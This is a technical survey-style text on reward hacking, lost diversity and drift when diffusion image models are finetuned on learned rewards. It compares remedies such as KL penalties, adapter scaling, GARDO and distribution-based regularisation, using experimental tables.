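Better optimisers raise the measured reward faster, but a higher reward does not always mean higher quality. Lee and colleagues say that their improved methods do not eliminate reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure. A learned reward only approximates human judgement, so its gradient points towards inputs that the reward model overrates as well as towards real improvements. An optimiser that follows an accurate gradient reaches both quickly.

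Clark and colleagues demonstrated reward hacking by deliberately rewarding a classifier's errors. They finetuned Stable Diffusion on prompts such as "mouse" and rewarded images that an ImageNet classifier labelled as cats. The finetuned model kept the shape of the mouse but gave it cat-like textures. The classifier relied heavily on texture, and finetuning with its gradient trained the image model to exploit that weakness directly.

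A small example shows why the damage can come late. Let each sample have two features: x₁, which people like, and x₂, say colour saturation, which they want near its usual level. True quality is x₁ − x₂²/2. The reward model has learned x₁ + x₂, because the better images in its training data happened to be slightly more saturated. The base model draws both features from a standard Gaussian, and finetuning can change only their means. The learned reward has the same slope in both directions, so training moves both means from 0 to a common value s:

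| Shift s | Gain in learned reward | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | −4 |

Quality improves at first, and nothing in the learned reward shows when it starts to fall.

### Exploitation, lost diversity and drift

Papers often use "reward hacking" for three different problems. One is exploiting errors in the reward, as in the example above. A perfect reward would remove this problem.

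A perfect reward would not prevent a loss of diversity. Suppose people rate a model's watercolours 8.0 on average and its photographs 7.9. The average reward is then highest when the model produces only watercolours, however small the difference. If the ratings were equal, every mixture would have the same average reward, so if random fluctuations in training made photographs rare, the objective would not bring them back.

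Drift is the distance between the finetuned distribution and the base model's. Finetuning is meant to cause some drift, but the rest is side effects, such as the extra zeros that appeared when Beyler and Bach rewarded brightness. Drift and diversity can change separately. Losing half of what the base model could produce gives a KL divergence of only log 2. In the example with two features, the model can drift arbitrarily far while its samples stay as varied as before.

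### What researchers have observed

In Clark and colleagues' aesthetic-reward experiment, the images improved at first and then collapsed to very similar high-scoring ones. Their largest model, trained on a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score, followed some prompts much better than the base model did. For example, it almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the base model did so less than half the time. But preference models tend to reward detail, and the finetuned model produced richly detailed images even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

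Other rewards failed differently. Training on CLIP similarity kept raising the score while image quality got worse. Training on a reward for images that are hard to compress eventually produced strong fine-grained texture and an octopus with more than eight arms.

Liang and colleagues, in their 2026 work on latent critics, describe a different pattern for each of two types of reward. With human-preference rewards, the model settles on recurring styles, colours and visual templates. With checkable rewards such as GenEval, the problem is usually worse and can appear very early in training. The requested objects are present, but backgrounds become simple or disappear and the same structures recur. It is hard to score well on an object-counting rule with the wrong number of objects, but the rest of the image doesn't affect the score.

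Even an exact physical law can be an incomplete reward. *PIRF* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) finetuned diffusion models that generate physical fields, such as the pressure and permeability of a porous material. The reward is the negative squared residual, where the residual measures how much a field violates its governing equation. A field can satisfy its equation and still be useless. For example, any constant field has zero residual under Burgers' equation, u_t + u u_x = 0.01 u_xx. In the paper's experiments, finetuning every layer eventually left unnatural empty regions in the porous-material fields, and the fluid-flow model with the lowest residual produced visibly distorted vortices.

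On the porous-material problem, the training data, which came from a conventional simulator, had a mean squared residual of 16.4, and the finetuned model reached 1.3. Yuan and colleagues present this as physical precision beyond that of the data. However, the residual is a numerical approximation on a grid, and valid solutions do not have a residual of zero. The lower figure may therefore be a warning sign that part of the improvement comes from fitting the approximation.

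### KL penalties

The standard remedy is a KL penalty, whose intended optimum is the tilted distribution. Liang and colleagues found that the penalty slows the growth of the reward, but that runs with and without it show similar hacking at comparable rewards. This suggests that the penalty mainly delays hacking.

In the example with two features, the KL divergence from the base model is s², so the penalised objective is 2s − βs², which is highest at s = 1/β. Training with the penalty follows the same line as training without it and stops at that point, so two runs with the same learned reward have exactly the same distribution, whether or not one of them had a penalty.

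The result changes if saturation has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1 in the base model's samples. Without a penalty, training still moves both means equally. When the learned reward has risen by 2, saturation has moved by 1, which is ten of the base model's standard deviations. The penalised optimum with the same learned reward moves x₁ by 1.98 and saturation by only 0.02. The penalty therefore blocks exploits that the base model would almost never produce, but not those already common in its output. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that tilting ranks equally common images by the measured reward alone. Plain backgrounds are probably common enough in a base model's output that a KL penalty would do little to prevent them.

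Liang and colleagues based their finding on sample images and did not measure hacking at equal reward. Measurements elsewhere support the penalty. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, from October 2026, varies the penalty weight β in RAM, a method that trains a model on its own finished images, weighted by reward. The model was SD3.5-M, and the reward was for rendering requested text accurately. Drift was measured as the Fréchet Inception Distance from the base model's images for the same prompt, and diversity as the average perceptual distance between images for one prompt. At a score of 96%, raising β from 2 to 5 reduced drift from 219 to 137 and raised diversity from 0.128 to 0.192. The base model's diversity was 0.258, so the stronger penalty recovered about half of the loss. Training to the same score took about twice as long with the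 stronger penalty.

A test with DiffusionNFT points the same way for image quality, but not for diversity. He and colleagues trained SD3.5-M on GenEval with and without a KL penalty. They measured HPSv3, a newer preference model that was not part of the training, and the diversity of the images:

| Training | Updates | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 63% | 9.7 | 21.8 |
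| No penalty | 400 | 94% | 5.7 | 11.8 |
| KL penalty | 400 | 72% | 11.5 | 13.9 |
| KL penalty | 1,200 | 90% | 10.0 | 13.7 |

At nearly the same GenEval score, the penalised model had a much higher HPSv3 score than the unpenalised model, but its diversity was only slightly better and far below the base model's. HPSv3 also fell between 400 and 1,200 updates, as expected if the penalty partly delays the damage. These results suggest that KL penalties do more than slow training down, but they also show that much of the problem remains with a penalty.

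Strengthening the penalty is not always an option. In the RAM experiments on GenEval, β = 3 reached 95% in all three training runs but β = 4 did not. A strong penalty can also prevent a model from learning something new. He et al. trained models to draw one to nine objects and tested them on ten, which the base model drew correctly 1% of the time. GRPO raised this to 28% without a penalty, 27% with a weak penalty and 9% with one four times as strong.

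### Early stopping and smaller adapter weights

Early stopping keeps a checkpoint from before quality declines. In the example with two features, the best point is s = 1, but finding it requires a measure of true quality because the learned reward rises throughout. Liang and colleagues consider early stopping an important safeguard even with their other remedies.

Clark and colleagues preferred to train the model fully and then scale the finetuning down. Multiplying the output of the low-rank adapters by a number α between 0 and 1 moves the model back towards the base model. As α increased, the images changed smoothly from the base model's style to the finetuned one. A user can choose α after training, whereas each KL weight requires a separate training run. They used α = 0.75 for the final samples from their largest model.

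They compared the three remedies by training on HPSv2 and testing on PickScore, and found that adapter scaling gave the best trade-off between the two scores. The comparison put the KL penalty at a disadvantage, because they computed it only at the last denoising step, although the early steps determine much of an image's content. They also did not measure diversity. Both scorers are finetuned versions of the same image–text model, OpenCLIP-H, so they are not independent and may share some of its errors.

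The physics experiments support the same idea with a different kind of reward. Yuan and colleagues averaged the finetuned weights with the base weights, which kept the vortices intact while the residual stayed low. They chose this partly because a KL penalty needs a second forward pass through the base model at every step. As a second remedy, they finetuned only the high-resolution layers. A physical residual depends on neighbouring grid points, so these layers can reduce it while the rest of the network keeps the overall structure. Training only the low-resolution layers failed to converge. The evidence on hacking consists of example fields. Restricting finetuning to the high-resolution layers would also work much less well for a reward based on object counts or layout.

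Attempts to add diversity directly were less successful. Clark and colleagues randomly switched off up to 95% of the aesthetic classifier's units during training, but the images still lost diversity. They also rewarded perceptual differences between images in the same batch. This made the images more varied, but lowered the aesthetic score and could make them overly stylised.

### Several rewards at once

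A second reward can help if it has different errors from the first, since an image then has to satisfy both. When Liang and colleagues added a preference reward to the GenEval reward, the model still drew the requested objects but with fuller backgrounds and more natural compositions. Hacking became milder and started later, but with enough training the model could still come to rely mainly on shortcuts.

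Combining rewards also made each one improve more slowly. After the same number of iterations on SD3.5-M, adding CLIP and HPSv2.1 to the GenEval reward lowered the GenEval score from 97.6% to 92.4% for their method and from 96.2% to 77.1% for GRPO. He and colleagues found that adding aesthetic and ImageReward scores, each weighted 0.1, to a text-rendering reward considerably slowed progress on text rendering.

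Images can look better without being more varied. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* includes two DiffusionNFT models with almost the same GenEval score, one trained on GenEval alone and the other on several rewards. Their diversity was 0.109 and 0.102, compared with 0.302 for the base model. The watercolour example would suggest this result, because a weighted sum of rewards is still a single score that is highest for particular images. A fault common to all the rewards can also remain in the sum, as with the excess detail in Clark and colleagues' model.

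### Penalising only the suspicious samples

A KL penalty on every sample also holds back those whose high reward is deserved. GARDO, the method of He and colleagues, applies it only where the reward looks unreliable. It ranks each image within its batch by the training reward and by two other scorers, the aesthetic classifier and ImageReward. The uncertainty of an image is

(share of the batch it beats on the training reward) − (average share it beats on the other two)

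GARDO penalises roughly the most uncertain tenth of the samples. It calculates an image's uncertainty as the fraction of the batch the image beats on the training reward, minus the average fraction it beats on the other rewards. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 20% and 30% on two other rewards has an uncertainty of 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.7.

GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current one at least every 100 updates, so that an outdated reference does not hold training back. The penalty therefore no longer limits the total distance from the base model, since many small permitted moves can add up. To encourage diversity, GARDO multiplies the advantage of each above-average image by its distance from the most similar image in the group. Because these distances are usually well below 1, the printed formula mostly shrinks the reward for near-duplicates,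 although the GARDO paper describes it as amplifying the reward for unusual images.

The results for GRPO on GenEval, after 2,000 updates, were:

| Method | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63% | 9.7 | 22.4 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 95% | 6.7 | 21.9 | 15.6 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 81% | 10.2 | 22.5 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without diversity weighting | 95% | 8.6 | 22.1 | 20.0 |
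| GARDO | 95% | 9.3 | 22.3 | 25.0 |

GARDO matched the unpenalised run on GenEval and avoided most of that run's decline on HPSv3, though its HPSv3 score stayed a little below the base model's. The diversity figure is less convincing, because the measure uses the same image features as the diversity weighting. With DiffusionNFT, GARDO reached 95% on GenEval in 400 updates and an HPSv3 score of 12.2, above the base model. But diversity was only 14.6, so the weighting did not prevent a large loss of diversity with DiffusionNFT.

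GARDO can detect only errors that the other two scorers do not share. If all three scorers overrate saturated images, the uncertainty is low and GARDO does not penalise those images.

He and colleagues also found a small improvement from removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. When all the images in a group score almost the same, this division turns tiny and possibly meaningless differences into large updates. Without it, HPSv3 rose from 6.7 to 6.9 in the unpenalised GenEval run and from 8.1 to 8.3 in the text-rendering run.

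### Rewarding the distribution

The most direct way to preserve diversity is to include the whole output distribution in the objective. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* does this with a method called DFR. It subtracts λ𝓡(p) from the average reward, where 𝓡 measures an undesirable property of the model's distribution p, such as its distance from the base distribution. The derivative of 𝓡 with respect to the probability of each sample turns this into an adjustment to that sample's reward. For one standard distance, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the adjustment is λ times

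(average distance from x to the current model's samples) − (average distance from x to the base model's samples)

Suppose the base model produces −1 and 1 equally often, but the finetuned model now produces almost only 1. Each sample receives a bonus equal to its average distance from the finetuned model's current samples minus its average distance from the base model's samples. A sample at 1 scores about 0 − 1 = −1, while a rare sample at −1 scores about 2 − 1 = 1, so training makes samples at −1 more common again. A sample at 5 scores only about 4 − 5 = −1 because it is also far from everything the base model produces. A bonus for distance from the current samples alone would have favoured 5 over −1.

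The adjustment is a number added to each sample's advantage, so neither the reward nor the distance has to be differentiable. But it can affect only samples that the model still generates, so a kind of sample that has disappeared completely gets no bonus. DFR also keeps the ordinary KL penalty and adds 3% to 9% to the time per update.

The experiments compared DFR with RAM at a score of 96% on each task. The RAM results below use the strongest penalty that reached this score in all three runs. The DreamSim version of DFR rewards only perceptual distance from the model's other images.

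| Method | GenEval: drift | GenEval: diversity | Text: drift | Text: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.302 | – | 0.258 |
| RAM with KL penalty | 120 | 0.174 | 137 | 0.192 |
| DFR with MMD | 111 | 0.196 | 125 | 0.197 |
| DFR with DreamSim | 114 | 0.225 | 136 | 0.224 |

The MMD version reduced drift on both tasks, but its gain in diversity on the text task was within the variation between runs. The DreamSim version gained the most diversity, though on a measure closely related to the one it optimised. All the finetuned models were still clearly less varied than the base model. DFR preserves the base model's biases along with its variety. It does not correct the reward, so a model can produce a wide range of images that all exploit the same error.

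### How to test for these failures

Reward hacking shows up as a gap between the training reward and scores that training did not use. Those scores should come from models as unrelated to the reward as possible. Clark and colleagues raised HPSv2 from 27.0 to 35.4 by training on it, but only to 28.7 by training on PickScore, about a fifth of the gain, even though both scorers are built from the same model. A score also stops being an independent test if a method for preventing reward hacking uses it. GARDO uses the aesthetic score and ImageReward to choose which samples to penalise, so HPSv3 and PickScore are better checks on it.

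Human ratings test the reward's errors most directly, provided that the prompts can expose them. Excess detail, for instance, is a fault only when someone has asked for a simple picture. Like preference models, ratings of single images don't detect a loss of diversity. If a model returns nearly the same attractive image for every random seed, each copy gets a high score. Raters need to see several images for each prompt to notice the repetition.

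Diversity measures compare many images generated from the same prompt. The DFR experiments used 64 images per prompt and averaged the distances between their features. The features should not be ones that the training rewarded. A high diversity value is not necessarily good, because random artefacts also make images differ.

Comparing methods after a fixed number of updates can be misleading, since a slow method may look safe only because it has optimised less. In the GARDO table, the run with a KL penalty has the best HPSv3 score but is 14 points behind on GenEval. Plotting reward against diversity or drift for each checkpoint helps distinguish a safer method from a slower one. Lee and colleagues plot reward against KL divergence. For deterministic samplers, where the path KL is undefined, they use the change in the mean of each sampling step instead. The DFR experiments compare the first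 checkpoint in each run that reaches a given reward.
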